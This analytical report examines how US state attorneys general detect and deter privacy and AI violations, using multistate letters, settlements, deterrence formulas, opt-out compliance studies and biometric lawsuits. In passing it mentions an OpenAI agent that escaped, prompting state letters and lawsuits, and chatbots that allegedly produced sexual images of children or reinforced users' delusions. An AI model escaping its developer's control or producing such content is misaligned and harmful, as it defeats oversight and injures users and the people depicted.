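PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* describes two more joint efforts, drawing on an analysis by Troutman. More than 40 attorneys general urged AI companies to make companion and therapy chatbots safer, especially for minors. They wanted conversations suited to the user's age, referrals to professionals when someone talks about self-harm, and fewer answers that reinforce delusions. In the other effort, 35 attorneys general demanded stronger safeguards from xAI after its chatbot Grok allegedly produced sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. Anyone on the social network X could see many of Grok's images, so the states needed no special powers to detect the problem.

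The letters show companies what attorneys general consider unacceptable years before a court could. They may also help states prepare lawsuits. Some of the 15 states that wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 about its escaped agent were among the eight that sued it in October. But an AI company can answer a letter by describing its existing safeguards, and the states then learn only what the company chose to tell them.

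### The AI task force and the Consortium

In November 2025 the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown, announced a task force on AI with the Attorney General Alliance. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that OpenAI and Microsoft are taking part. The task force is supposed to develop safeguards for consumers, especially children, and to give attorneys general, companies, police and AI experts a standing forum to discuss new risks.

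So far, that forum is its main visible product. It could help with detection if developers used it to warn states about faults before anyone complained. But participation is voluntary, and a company has little reason to disclose damaging facts to people who can sue it. Regular meetings could also make attorneys general reluctant to sue companies they work with. Neither North Carolina nor Utah was among the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026, which could reflect this reluctance, a preference for negotiation, or coincidence.

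California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon formed the Consortium of Privacy Regulators in April 2025, and Minnesota and New Hampshire joined that October. The members, none of which are companies, meet regularly, share expertise and coordinate investigations. Their privacy laws are similar enough that a method developed in one state often works in another. This is a big help to an office with only two lawyers and a technologist.

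In a joint sweep in 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut asked businesses that appeared to ignore the Global Privacy Control signal to comply. When the states announced the sweep, they did not name the businesses or say how many had failed to honor the signal, so it is hard to judge how well the sweep worked.

In the sweep, the offices checked websites themselves and found apparent violations that few visitors would have noticed, whereas the letters to AI companies depended on a leak or a newspaper story. Cooperation also improves this kind of test, because some websites honour the signal only for visitors from states that require it. An office testing from Connecticut could find a site compliant while a tester in another state got a different result. But any one of the three offices could have started the sweep, and California had already run several alone.

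### Does coordination find anything new?

| Joint effort | What first revealed the problem | What the states added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta multistate | Leaked research in the press | Confidential documents, a trial, enforceable limits |
| Letter to AI companies, August 2025 | Leaked chatbot rules in the press | A public warning |
| Letter to xAI | Images that users could see | A demand for stronger safeguards |
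| Letter to OpenAI, August 2026 | The hacked company and the press | A demand to preserve evidence |
| Opt-out sweep | The states' own checks | Letters to businesses |

On this record, coordination mostly strengthens cases that someone else has already uncovered. The attorneys general's notice in the Character.AI bankruptcy, for example, came two years after the first family sued. The sweep is the exception, but it looked for a violation that anyone with a browser could test for.

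In principle, 50 offices should detect more faults than one. Suppose each had a 2 percent chance of spotting a particular fault. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would spot it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent, and that office could then tell the rest. Sharing complaints also helps offices notice faults. Consumer Sentinel, a database run by the Federal Trade Commission, already lets state offices search complaints from across the country, so an office can see a pattern in three similar complaints from each of ten states.

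However, the offices' chances of detecting a fault are far from independent, since they read the same newspapers and run similar complaint portals. If a fault is invisible to all of them, the chance of detecting it is zero even with 50 offices.

Pooling data is more promising for detecting discrimination that shows only across many people. Suppose a hiring tool approves 60 percent of applicants from one group and 50 percent from another. An investigator with only 50 applications from each group would usually miss the gap. Eight states that each obtained that many would together have 400 from each group, enough to detect the gap about 80 percent of the time. They could send matching demands to the company that sells the tool and share one statistician.

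None of the joint efforts in the table did this. The states would have to make sure that employers in all eight used the same version of the tool and set it up similarly, or the combined result could hide a problem in one state. They would also need agreements to share applicants' records, and some states, such as Texas, might have to prove intent while others would not. Above all, at least one office would need a reason to suspect that particular tool before the eight could demand the data.

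## What do companies pay and change, and is it enough to deter?

Few companies will ever pay attorneys general close to the $12.1 billion that Meta guaranteed in its multistate settlement. An ordinary privacy settlement costs about $100,000 to $3 million. Connecticut's figures are unusually complete because its Office of the Attorney General gave both the payment and the number of residents affected for five data breach settlements in 2025. The table adds two other states' settlements with Illuminate, one of those companies, and a much larger settlement with General Motors (GM), which deliberately sold its customers' data.

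| Company | State | Payment | People affected | Payment per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illuminate | New York | $1.7 million | 1.7 million | $1.00 |
| Illuminate | California | $3.25 million | 3 million | $1.08 |
| PharMerica | Connecticut | $200,000 | 105,057 | $1.90 |
| WebTPA | Connecticut | $200,000 | 49,855 | $4.01 |
| Illuminate | Connecticut | $150,000 | 28,610 | $5.24 |
| Fresenius | Connecticut | $116,085 | 9,483 | $12.24 |
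| General Motors | 36 states | $220 million | About 10.3 million | About $21 |
| Omni Healthcare | Connecticut | $105,000 | 330 | $318 |

Some of these counts are uncertain. For Illuminate, which sells software to schools, the table uses 28,610 Connecticut students, from the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). The office's annual report also gives 26,680, which would make the payment $5.62 per student. The settlement announcement gives the number of Californian students as both 3 million and "more than 434,000". The lower figure would raise California's payment to $7.49 per student. For GM, the payment comes from Smalley's *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (2026), and the number of drivers comes from Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. Some of those drivers may live outside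 the 36 states.

The Connecticut payments hardly depend on how many people a breach affected. PharMerica, which supplies medicines to nursing homes, exposed 318 times as many residents' data as Omni did but paid less than twice as much. Both companies were late to notify people. Omni took more than 14 months to report its breach to the state, and PharMerica stopped writing to the families of dead patients when the only address it had for them was a medical facility. The amounts look more like a flat charge for poor conduct than a charge per victim. That charge may be rising, since Nextiva and Horne, which notified people even later, paid only $15,000 each in 2024.

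When a breach affects people in many states, one state's payment can understate what the company owes in total. PharMerica's breach affected more than 5.8 million people nationwide. If every state had obtained $1.90 per person, the company would have paid about $11 million. Reporting a breach is compulsory, but most companies that report one pay Connecticut nothing. The office described five breach settlements from 2025, about one for every 366 breach notices it received that year. Many of the other companies may have had reasonable security and still lost data to a skilled attacker, so this ratio doesn't measure a careless company's chance of paying.

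### California's privacy settlements

California's attorney general has announced at least nine settlements under the state's general privacy act. GM's was the eighth (California Attorney General, *When It Comes to Data Privacy*, 2026), and Lyft's followed in October (California Attorney General, *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview*, 2026). The other settlement amounts come mostly from two law firms' summaries, Quinn Emanuel's *Regulatory Enforcement of State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2024) and a table by Lowenstein Sandler (2026). Healthline's comes from Duball's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*.

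| Company | Date | Payment | Main allegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Ignored opt-out requests |
| DoorDash | February 2024 | $375,000 | Sold customers' data without notice or an opt-out |
| Tilting Point Media | June 2024 | $500,000 | Collected children's data through a game |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Opt-outs did not work |
| Sling TV | October 2025 | $530,000 | Misdirected people who wanted to opt out |
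| Jam City | November 2025 | $1.4 million | No opt-out in 20 of 21 games |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Opt-outs did not cover all of a user's devices |
| General Motors | May 2026 | $12.75 million | Sold driving and location data |
| Lyft | October 2026 | $1.8 million | No opt-out in the app |

The median payment is $1.4 million, and seven of the nine cases concern a missing or faulty way to opt out. An investigator can find most such faults by using the product. California's separate privacy agency, now called CalPrivacy, obtains similar sums. In November 2026 it announced a $1.55 million fine for the car rental company Hertz (CalPrivacy, *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026). The same month, FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million over data it shared with advertisers (Law360, *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*).

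These payments could legally be much larger. The California act allows $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for intentional ones, according to Quinn Emanuel. Disney's payment equals the penalty for only 1,100 unintentional violations, though its streaming services must have millions of Californian viewers. A court that counted each viewer as a violation could have imposed billions. But both sides bargain knowing that a judge might refuse to count that way, and that a trial would occupy much of the state's small privacy team for years.

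Whether Disney's $2.75 million payment is enough to deter depends on how much the company gained by mishandling opt-outs, which neither side has published. Disney takes in $2.75 million about every 15 minutes, but comparing the payment with revenue doesn't show whether it exceeded the gain.

### Texas and Google

Texas has obtained far more from large technology companies than other states have. Meta agreed to pay it $1.4 billion over facial recognition, and in May 2025 Google agreed to pay it $1.375 billion, about $44 per Texan, to end two lawsuits from 2022. One Google suit concerned location tracking and the browser's private "Incognito" mode, and the other concerned biometric data such as voiceprints and face measurements, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025) compares Google's settlement with the $391.5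 million it paid 40 states in 2022 over location tracking, an average of just under $10 million each. The Texas Attorney General said no other single state had obtained more than $93 million from Google for similar violations.

Google paid even though it had been winning in court. In January 2025 an appeals court ruled that the company's ties to Texas were too weak for the state to sue it there over location and search data. Texas had appealed, and Google may have feared a large loss in the biometric case. The state's biometric law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so a million violations could have cost $25 billion.

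The settlement seems to have changed little about Google's products. Google said the claims concerned policies it had "long since changed". Bloomberg Law describes only one change, to the wording of Google's privacy disclosures, and Google said it had already made or announced that change. Inquirer's *Texas secures $1.38 billion settlement with Google* reports that Google admitted no wrongdoing and that the state did not disclose the terms or say how it would use the money.

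Even so, another company considering similar conduct now has reason to fear a lawsuit from Texas. The private law firm that ran the cases could collect up to 18 percent of the net recovery in the biometric case and up to 27 percent in the location case. Those fees reduce what Texas keeps but don't weaken deterrence, because Google pays the same total either way.

### What companies promise, and who checks

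Most settlements also require a company to change how it works. After a breach, they usually require a written security programme. WebTPA, which administers health benefits, must enforce multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), restrict access to data and monitor its systems. Illuminate must keep an inventory of its data, limit how long it stores data, run simulated attacks on its own systems and obtain an assessment from an outside firm. PharMerica must plan how to notify the next of kin of patients who have died.

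When a company has itself misused data, the terms restrict what it may do with data. In its California settlement, GM agreed to delete its retained driving data within 180 days, except data kept for certain internal uses or with customers' express consent. It must also ask the two data brokers that bought the data to delete them, and it may not sell driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Under the settlement with 36 states, GM needs customers' express consent before it collects or shares their driving and location data, and it must supervise dealers more closely so that they do not enrol people without permission.

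How well a state can check a company's promise depends mainly on whether outsiders can see the result. Anyone can open Lyft's app and look for the opt-out the company promised, but to confirm that GM has deleted a driver's trip data from every server, the state has to rely on GM's records and on people who have access to them.

The most common check is a report by the company to the attorney general. Jam City must file one every year for three years, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Disney must report on its progress at 60-day checkpoints, according to *California Attorney General Secures Record CCPA Settlement* (Mushahwar and Wagner, 2026). Such reports cost the state little, and they force someone at the company to investigate and answer in writing. But an honest report can still be wrong. The attorneys general who sued GM allege that it mistakenly told more than 370,000 customers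 that they were not in Smart Driver, its driver-monitoring programme. According to the California Attorney General, GM also had an internal privacy programme that required it to tell customers which parties might receive their data, and it sold the data anyway. Requiring a company to set up another internal programme is therefore weak protection unless someone outside the company examines how it works. Both GM settlements add some outside scrutiny. The 36-state settlement requires external assessments, and California's requires GM to send its privacy assessments to the state.

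TicketNetwork's settlement with Connecticut shows why a company's word is not enough. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025) gives the sequence:

- **9 November 2023.** The office sends a cure notice. TicketNetwork's privacy notice is largely unreadable, leaves out key rights, and offers ways to exercise those rights that do not work.
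- **8 January 2024.** The 60-day cure period ends.
- **December 2024.** TicketNetwork finally corrects the faults, after repeatedly claiming that it had already done so.
- **8 July 2025.** The office announces the settlement.

TicketNetwork paid $85,000, or about $250 for each day it was late. It must now review its privacy notice every year, record customers' requests about their data and report the figures to the state. The office could tell the company's claims were false just by reading a web page. If TicketNetwork had falsely claimed to have deleted data or corrected a biased model, the office would probably have needed internal records to find out.

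A company that breaks a settlement risks more than it did the first time. If a court has entered the settlement as a judgment, the attorney general can ask the judge to hold the company in contempt. An assurance of voluntary compliance is often weaker, but under Texas's consumer protection statute, breaking one is prima facie evidence of a violation. These consequences follow only if the office notices the breach, so a company may get away with breaking a promise that is hard for outsiders to check.

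### When a violation pays

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice between a gain and a risk of punishment. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the theory for public enforcers in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000). For a company that cares only about money, a violation pays if

*G* > *p* × *F*

To deter, the expected penalty, which is its probability (*p*) times its size (*F*), must exceed the gain (*G*). *F* must therefore exceed *G* ÷ *p*.

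If a company has a 5 percent chance of being penalized, the Texas AI act's $200,000 maximum for a single uncurable violation gives an expected penalty of $10,000. That would deter a violation that gains the company $8,000, but not one that gains it $1 million. To deter the second, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million ÷ 0.05, or $20 million. That is 100 times the Texas maximum, so the attorney general would have to persuade a court to count more than 100 violations. If the court also made the company give up its $1 million gain, the penalty would still have to exceed $19 million.

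Higher penalties are unlikely to make up for weak detection when AI failures are opaque. Under the formula, a state that halves the chance of a penalty can make up for it by doubling the penalty. Becker pointed out that this is tempting, because investigators cost money and a higher fine costs the state very little. But if a company has only a one in 1,000 chance of paying for an opaque failure, the penalty for a $1 million gain must exceed $1 billion. Few judges would impose that, and few companies could pay it.

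Polinsky and Shavell also consider how much harm a violation does. If the penalty equals the harm divided by *p*, the company's expected penalty equals the harm, and it will break the rule only when it gains more than others lose. If the $1 million violation does $3 million of harm and the chance of detection is 5 percent, the penalty would be $60 million. Setting penalties this way makes sense for accidents and pollution, where some harm may be worth tolerating. But the law wants to prevent deliberate discrimination however profitable it is, so the penalty for it has to exceed the company's gain divided by *p*, even if the measurable harm is small.

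GM's sales of driving data are a rare case where a company's settlement payments can be compared with what it made. California's attorney general reports that GM made about $20 million nationwide by selling the data to the two brokers from 2020 to 2024. GM has agreed to pay $12.75 million to California and $220 million to the other 36 states, a total of nearly 12 times what it made. Ignoring the delay before payment, GM should have expected to lose money on the sales if it saw at least a 9 percent chance of having to pay that much. Texas's suit, which seeks up to $10,000 per violation, could add to the total.

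By this measure, the penalty was large. Whether it would have deterred GM depends on how likely its managers thought they were to be caught, and they had some reason to think the chance was low. Customers could not see the sales, which became widely known only through a newspaper article. But California's privacy agency had begun looking into connected cars in 2023, before the article, so GM might have been caught anyway. The $20 million leaves out any other benefit to GM, such as the extra subscribers Smart Driver brought to OnStar, its paid in-car service.

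Some AI penalties would be too small to deter violations even if detection were certain. Suppose a frontier developer covered by New York's RAISE Act skipped a safety test it had promised, released its model two weeks earlier and earned an extra $5 million. After paying the $1 million maximum for a first violation, it would be $4 million better off. An attorney general could seek more by proving several violations or by also suing under another law.

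### Cure periods, delay and insolvency

The simple formula assumes that a company pays the full penalty immediately. But companies can often fix the violation, pay years later or go bankrupt. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the example of a $1 million gain and a 5 percent chance of a penalty.

| Change | Penalty needed to deter |
| --- | --- |
| None | More than $20 million |
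| Penalty comes five years after the gain | More than $32.2 million |
| Half of the companies caught can cure and pay nothing | More than $40 million |
| Every company caught can cure and pay nothing | No penalty is enough |
| Company has only $5 million | No penalty is enough |

A company that corrects a violation during the cure period usually keeps what it earned before the attorney general notified it. TicketNetwork paid because it missed its deadline of 8 January 2024. If it had rewritten its privacy notice by then, it would have paid nothing for the earlier months, when customers couldn't use the notice.

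There is still a good argument for cure periods. Many companies break privacy rules out of confusion or neglect, and a letter gets them to comply faster than a lawsuit would. By July 2025, the Connecticut Attorney General's office had sent more than two dozen cure notices about privacy notices. Nearly all the companies complied promptly, though TicketNetwork did not. A state could keep most of this benefit by allowing cures only during a new law's first year or two, or only for minor violations. Connecticut's guaranteed cure period ended after 18 months. California's had ended by the time its Attorney General announced the DoorDash settlement and warned that "violations cannot be cured".

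Delay weakens a penalty because money paid later costs less. If a company can earn 10 percent a year on its money, as assumed in the table, a $20 million penalty in five years costs it the equivalent of $12.4 million today. With a 5 percent chance of having to pay, the expected penalty is about $620,000. Spreading the payments over ten years weakens Meta's multistate settlement in the same way. Managers may discount a penalty even more heavily than the company does, because the person who earned a bonus from the violation may have left by the time the state collects.

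A state cannot collect more than a company has. If a start-up has $5 million and a 5 percent chance of being penalized, its expected penalty is at most $250,000, whatever the statute allows. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when offenders cannot pay more, the state has to spend more on catching them. For the expected penalty to outweigh a $1 million gain, this start-up's chance of being penalized would have to exceed 20 percent.

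The state's claim also competes with a bankrupt company's other debts, and in a liquidation, federal law generally puts penalties that compensate nobody behind ordinary creditors. Attorneys general can still protect people's data during a bankruptcy. Connecticut intervened in the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe to make sure that any buyer would respect customers' rights over their genetic data. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, 42 attorneys general opposed a planned sale of users' private chats, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither effort gives a start-up's founders a reason to fear a penalty before they release a dangerous product.

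### Reputation and forced redesign

Bad publicity can cost a company more than a penalty, and it comes sooner. GM ended Smart Driver in 2024 after the *New York Times* reported on the program, about two years before GM settled with California or the other 36 states. In the deterrence formula, lost customers add to *F*. Even a small settlement can help deter if customers learn something new from news of it and leave.

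How much reputational damage adds to a company's legal penalties depends on who was harmed. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found that companies caught misstating their accounts lost about 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, found almost no such loss for companies that broke environmental laws. This is probably because investors who feel cheated can take their money elsewhere, while people who live near a polluting factory are often not its customers.

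A biased hiring tool harms job applicants, but employers are the ones who buy it. The seller may therefore lose little business over applicants' anger unless employers start to fear being sued themselves. A chatbot that harms its own users is a greater commercial risk to its developer, because users can stop using it or their parents can make them stop.

Redesigning a product deters violations only if it costs the company more than obeying the law would have. The law already required Lyft's in-app opt-out, so adding it ends the violation but doesn't penalize Lyft for having broken the law. GM's five-year ban goes further, because GM could otherwise have resumed sales with proper notice and consent. At the earlier rate of $4 million to $5 million a year, a nationwide five-year ban would have cost GM $20 million to $25 million in revenue, more than California's penalty. The real cost is probably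 lower, since GM had already stopped the sales.

An order to retrain or withdraw a model could cost an AI company far more than any penalty in the tables above, and it would avoid the problem of counting violations. But none of the ordinary settlements described here includes such an order, so developers have little reason yet to expect one.

### Do more websites comply after enforcement?

The best evidence on compliance comes from researchers who sent the Global Privacy Control opt-out signal to thousands of websites. Many sites store each visitor's choice in a short code, called a privacy string, that advertisers can read. If the signal doesn't change the string to "opted out", the site is probably ignoring the opt-out.

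Hausladen, Wang and colleagues checked 11,708 sites in three rounds for *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025). Only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data used any of the four kinds of privacy record the researchers could read. For *One String to Rule Them All* (2026), Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 popular sites from California in 2025 and examined an older and a newer kind of string separately.

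| Measured | What the researchers counted | Sites that registered the opt-out | Latest California action before it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | All of a site's strings | 44% of 3,226 | Sweep of large employers, 2023 |
| February 2024 | All of a site's strings | 43% of 3,402 | Streaming sweep, January 2024 |
| April 2024 | All of a site's strings | 45% of 3,566 | DoorDash settlement, February 2024 |
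| August 2025 | Older string | 47% of 1,310 | Healthline settlement, July 2025 |
| August 2025 | Newer string | 47% of 1,092 | Healthline settlement, July 2025 |

Three years after Sephora paid $1.2 million for ignoring this signal, fewer than half of the measurable sites were registering it properly. That share did not clearly jump after the streaming sweep or the DoorDash settlement. This is discouraging, since anyone can test compliance with a browser.

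The share of sites with the newer string that set it correctly did rise, from 15 percent in April 2024, according to Hausladen and colleagues, to 47 percent 16 months later, according to Aziz and Wilson. Enforcement may have contributed, but the two studies sampled different sites, and the string was still new in 2024. Software suppliers could also explain much of the change. OneTrust alone provides the consent software for nearly 18 percent of the sites that Aziz and Wilson reached, so a single update could make hundreds of sites comply at once. If so, an attorney general might achieve more by pressing a few suppliers than by writing to their customers one by one.

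Tracking can continue after an opt-out is registered. In Aziz and Wilson's tests, which also covered other ways of opting out, 57 to 64 percent of sites loaded fewer tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit to an advertiser) after the opt-out, but only 5 to 7 percent stopped loading them completely. Some of the remaining tracking may be legal, because the California act lets a site share data with service providers under contract, but outsiders can't see the contracts to check. A 2026 audit by webXray found thousands of sites ignoring the signal, which the company called "industrial-scale noncompliance", according to PYMNTS. But Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray markets its tool to lawyers looking for violations, so the company has an interest in finding many.

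None of these studies isolates the effect of enforcement, partly because of their timing. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) notes that researchers had mostly measured the periods just before and after a law took effect, not the periods around later enforcement. California's amended privacy act took effect in January 2023, five months after the Sephora settlement, so a comparison of 2022 with 2023 would mix the effects of the two. The amendment may also have made some sites worse. According to *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024), an earlier study found that some sites stopped offering any way to opt out once the amendment was in force. The August 2025 measurements came too early to show any effect of the Sling, Jam City, Disney and Lyft settlements.

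*PrivAudit* (2026) compared websites that the California act covers with websites it does not, and found that both groups set cookies, especially those of outside companies, at similar rates. This suggests that neither the law nor its enforcement has reduced tracking much, but the act regulates the sale and sharing of data, not the setting of cookies, and many sites outside its scope follow parts of it anyway. If enforcement has influenced both groups, comparing them will understate its effect.

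An attorney general could get a much better answer at little cost. The office could test several hundred sites, send letters to a randomly chosen half of those that fail, and retest both halves six months later. The difference between the two halves would show how much a letter achieves. To measure how much a publicised sweep deters companies that receive no letter, the office could run one in some randomly chosen industries and compare them with the others.

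Some companies don't comply because they don't know that the act covers them, and others because they have installed software that doesn't work, so low compliance doesn't prove that companies have calculated that breaking the law is profitable. The quick response to Connecticut's notices suggests that neglect is common. A larger penalty would have little effect on a company that has never thought about the rule, although news of a penalty might prompt its lawyers to check. The deterrence formula better fits a company like GM, which sold data under contracts and knew what it was selling.

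Research on water pollution shows that penalties can deter companies that have not been caught. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a state fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds, mostly because other mills took the regulator more seriously. Warnings and other actions without a fine had no detectable effect. But the mills had to measure their own discharges and regularly report them to the regulator, so each manager knew that the state would probably see a violation. A company with a biased hiring model has much less reason to expect the state to notice.

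## What do private lawsuits find and deter that attorneys general do not?

When the people a company harms can sue it, enforcement doesn't depend only on a busy attorney general's office. Illinois and Texas allow a rough test of how much difference that makes. Both states passed similar laws that require companies to get people's consent before recording biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints or face geometry. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 lets the people affected sue. Under the Texas law of 2009, only the attorney general can sue, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act* page. Facebook faced suits under both laws over the same software.

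### Facebook's face recognition in two states

In 2011 Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions, which scanned the faces in users' photos, stored a template of each user's face and suggested names for the people in new pictures. Illinois users sued in 2015 under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that ended the case, describes long disputes over whether the users had suffered a real injury, whether California law applied instead, and whether the software scanned faces in the act's sense of the term.

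The two sides first agreed on $550 million. Judge James Donato refused to approve that deal, partly because it did not seem to require meaningful changes by Facebook. Under the revised deal, Facebook paid $650 million, turned face recognition off by default for all users worldwide who had not chosen it, and agreed to delete class members' face templates unless they expressly consented. Donato approved it in February 2021.

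Texas sued a year later, in February 2022. Its biometric privacy law had gone unused until then, according to The Record's *A long-dormant Texas privacy law is finally being put to use*. Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, had already announced in November 2021 that it would end face recognition and delete more than a billion templates, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas for allegedly violating biometric privacy* (2024). Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

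| | Illinois | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may sue | The people affected | The attorney general |
| Sum per violation | $1,000, or $5,000 if reckless or intentional | Up to $25,000 |
| First suit against Facebook | 2015 | February 2022 |
| Settlement | $650 million | $1.4 billion over five years |
| Average | About $94 per class member | About $45 per resident |
| Who received the money | Users who filed claims, and their lawyers | The state, and the private firms it hired |
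| Private lawyers' fees | $97.5 million | $143 million |
| Changes at the company | Face recognition off by default, templates deleted | A ban on breaking the biometric law, a procedure for consulting the state |
| Suits under the law | More than 2,250 from 2019 to 2025 | Two publicly known |

Nearly 1.6 million people filed claims in the Illinois case, about 22 percent of an estimated 6.9 million class members. Donato noted that 4 to 9 percent is typical in consumer class actions. Each claimant was due a cheque for $397, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Nearly 1.6M Illinois Facebook users to receive $397 check*, and everyone else in the class got nothing. Meta's Texas users received no direct payment. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the payment goes to the state and that the attorney general's office did not say where in the state's accounts it would end up.

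The Texas judgment forbids Meta from breaking the biometric law, which Meta already had to obey. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the judgment also lets Meta notify the attorney general of a planned or current use of biometric data, and the attorney general can then object, ask for more information or do nothing. This could give Texas early warning of a new product, but Meta chooses what to submit, and the judgment limits the actions Texas can later bring against Meta.

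### How much the right to sue explains

The two suits are better evidence that private plaintiffs will sue when an attorney general doesn't than that they can find what an attorney general can't. A failure of detection doesn't explain the seven years between the suits. Anyone who received a tag suggestion could see that Facebook recognised faces, and an attorney general could have demanded the details in 2011. After an audit by Ireland's data protection commissioner, Facebook turned the feature off for European users in 2012, three years before anyone sued in Illinois.

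The states' laws also differ in more than who may sue. The Texas Lawbook, a legal news site, describes the Illinois act as the more restrictive of the two. It requires, for instance, written consent and a published schedule for destroying the data. The right to sue also didn't produce results quickly. Plaintiffs filed only about two BIPA suits a year from 2008 to 2016, according to *DMCAR Trend #4*, an analysis by Duane Morris, a firm that defends companies. Edelson, one of the three firms that represented the Facebook users, is a Chicago firm that specialises in suing technology companies. Without such a firm nearby, Illinois might have waited longer for results too.

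Texas could build on the Illinois case. Biometric Update's *Meta's $1.4B settlement in Texas biometric data privacy lawsuit approved* reports Meta's complaint that the state sued only after a court had approved the $650 million settlement. By then the public record explained how Tag Suggestions worked, and Facebook had shown that it would pay a large sum to avoid a trial. Texas obtained more than twice as much money in less than half the time. That is a good result for public enforcement with a $25,000 penalty, but the state took far less risk than the lawyers who brought the first case under an untested statute. Donato wrote that no government body took part in the Illinois case and that the class had acted "more as private attorney generals".

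The Illinois suit probably deserves more credit than the Texas one for the changes at Facebook, though not all of it. JURIST's *Facebook settles landmark privacy class action suit for $650M* (2021) reports that Facebook made face recognition opt-in during 2019, partly in response to the suit. But the Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion settlement with Facebook that July also contained terms on consent to face recognition. When Meta abandoned the technology in 2021, it cited public concerns and unclear regulation. Texas sued three months later, so its suit can't have caused that decision, although fear of one might have contributed.

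### Thousands of suits against two

The number of suits differs far more than the size of the settlements. Duane Morris counted 362 BIPA suits in 2022, 417 in 2023 and 427 in 2024. Legal Newsline (2026), using the same firm's figures, reports more than 300 in each of the three years before that. The Texas attorney general sued Meta and then, in October 2022, Google (Fox Business' *Google sued by Texas attorney general over alleged biometric data violations*). No third suit under the Texas law is publicly known.

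That count understates how active Texas has been. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) lists suits against Netflix, WhatsApp and Discord in one month, all under the state's consumer protection statute. The Illinois total also includes overlapping suits against the same companies.

Even so, the two laws have been enforced against very different defendants. Most BIPA suits are against ordinary employers that scan workers' fingerprints when they clock in. In Texas, both known defendants are among the largest companies in the world. A warehouse with a fingerprint clock has had to take the possibility of a biometric suit seriously in Illinois, but has had little reason to expect one from the attorney general in Texas. Local employers that buy a biased screening tool would probably also have more reason to expect a private suit than one from an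 attorney general, if anyone could detect the bias.

Whether the suits made employers comply is harder to establish. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose Illinois employees used fingerprint scans, did not ask one long-serving manager for consent until 2018, ten years after the act passed and about when suits were multiplying. The timing fits deterrence, but this is only one company. There is also some evidence that a law can deter without being enforced. In January 2018 Google did not offer users in Illinois or Texas an app feature that matched selfies with paintings, although Texas had never enforced its law.

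Vermont's attorney general and the American Civil Liberties Union both sued Clearview AI, which built a face recognition database from photos on the web, after the *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020. Vermont sued in March, but its case stalled over whether the state could sue Clearview there. The ACLU sued in May under Illinois's biometric privacy law, BIPA, and its case ended in 2022 when Clearview promised to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide. The private suit got a result sooner, but both plaintiffs learned of the company through the newspaper's reporting.

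### Who comes first?

Research on other kinds of wrongdoing is mixed on whether private lawyers uncover violations themselves or follow government investigations. Robert Lande and Joshua Davis examined 40 large private antitrust cases in *Benefits from Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2008). They concluded that private lawyers had first uncovered almost half of the violations, and that many of the other cases had a mixed public and private origin. They chose cases that had succeeded, so their results probably overstate how often private lawyers uncover violations first.

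In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Lawyers for shareholders revealed very few of them, even though the sample came largely from cases in which shareholders had sued. Employees, journalists and industry regulators each revealed more than the federal securities regulator, which revealed about 7 percent.

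The difference may come from who the victims are. The victim of a price-fixing cartel is often a business that follows prices closely and can ask a lawyer about a suspicious rise, while a shareholder in a company with false accounts sees only the accounts. A job applicant screened out by a model is more like the shareholder.

Private suits over data breaches add little detection, because they nearly always follow the company's own notice, which is how victims learn of a breach. But they make a breach more expensive for many companies that no attorney general ever penalises. Duane Morris (2026) counts 109 data breach class actions in 2018 and 1,822 in 2025, while EPIC counted 66 public enforcement cases over breaches nationwide in five years. Goldberg and Hansen object to what they call piggyback suits, which lawyers file after a company has already fixed a problem, sometimes with a regulator's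 help. They give no figure for how common these are.

### Workday and the repeated rejection

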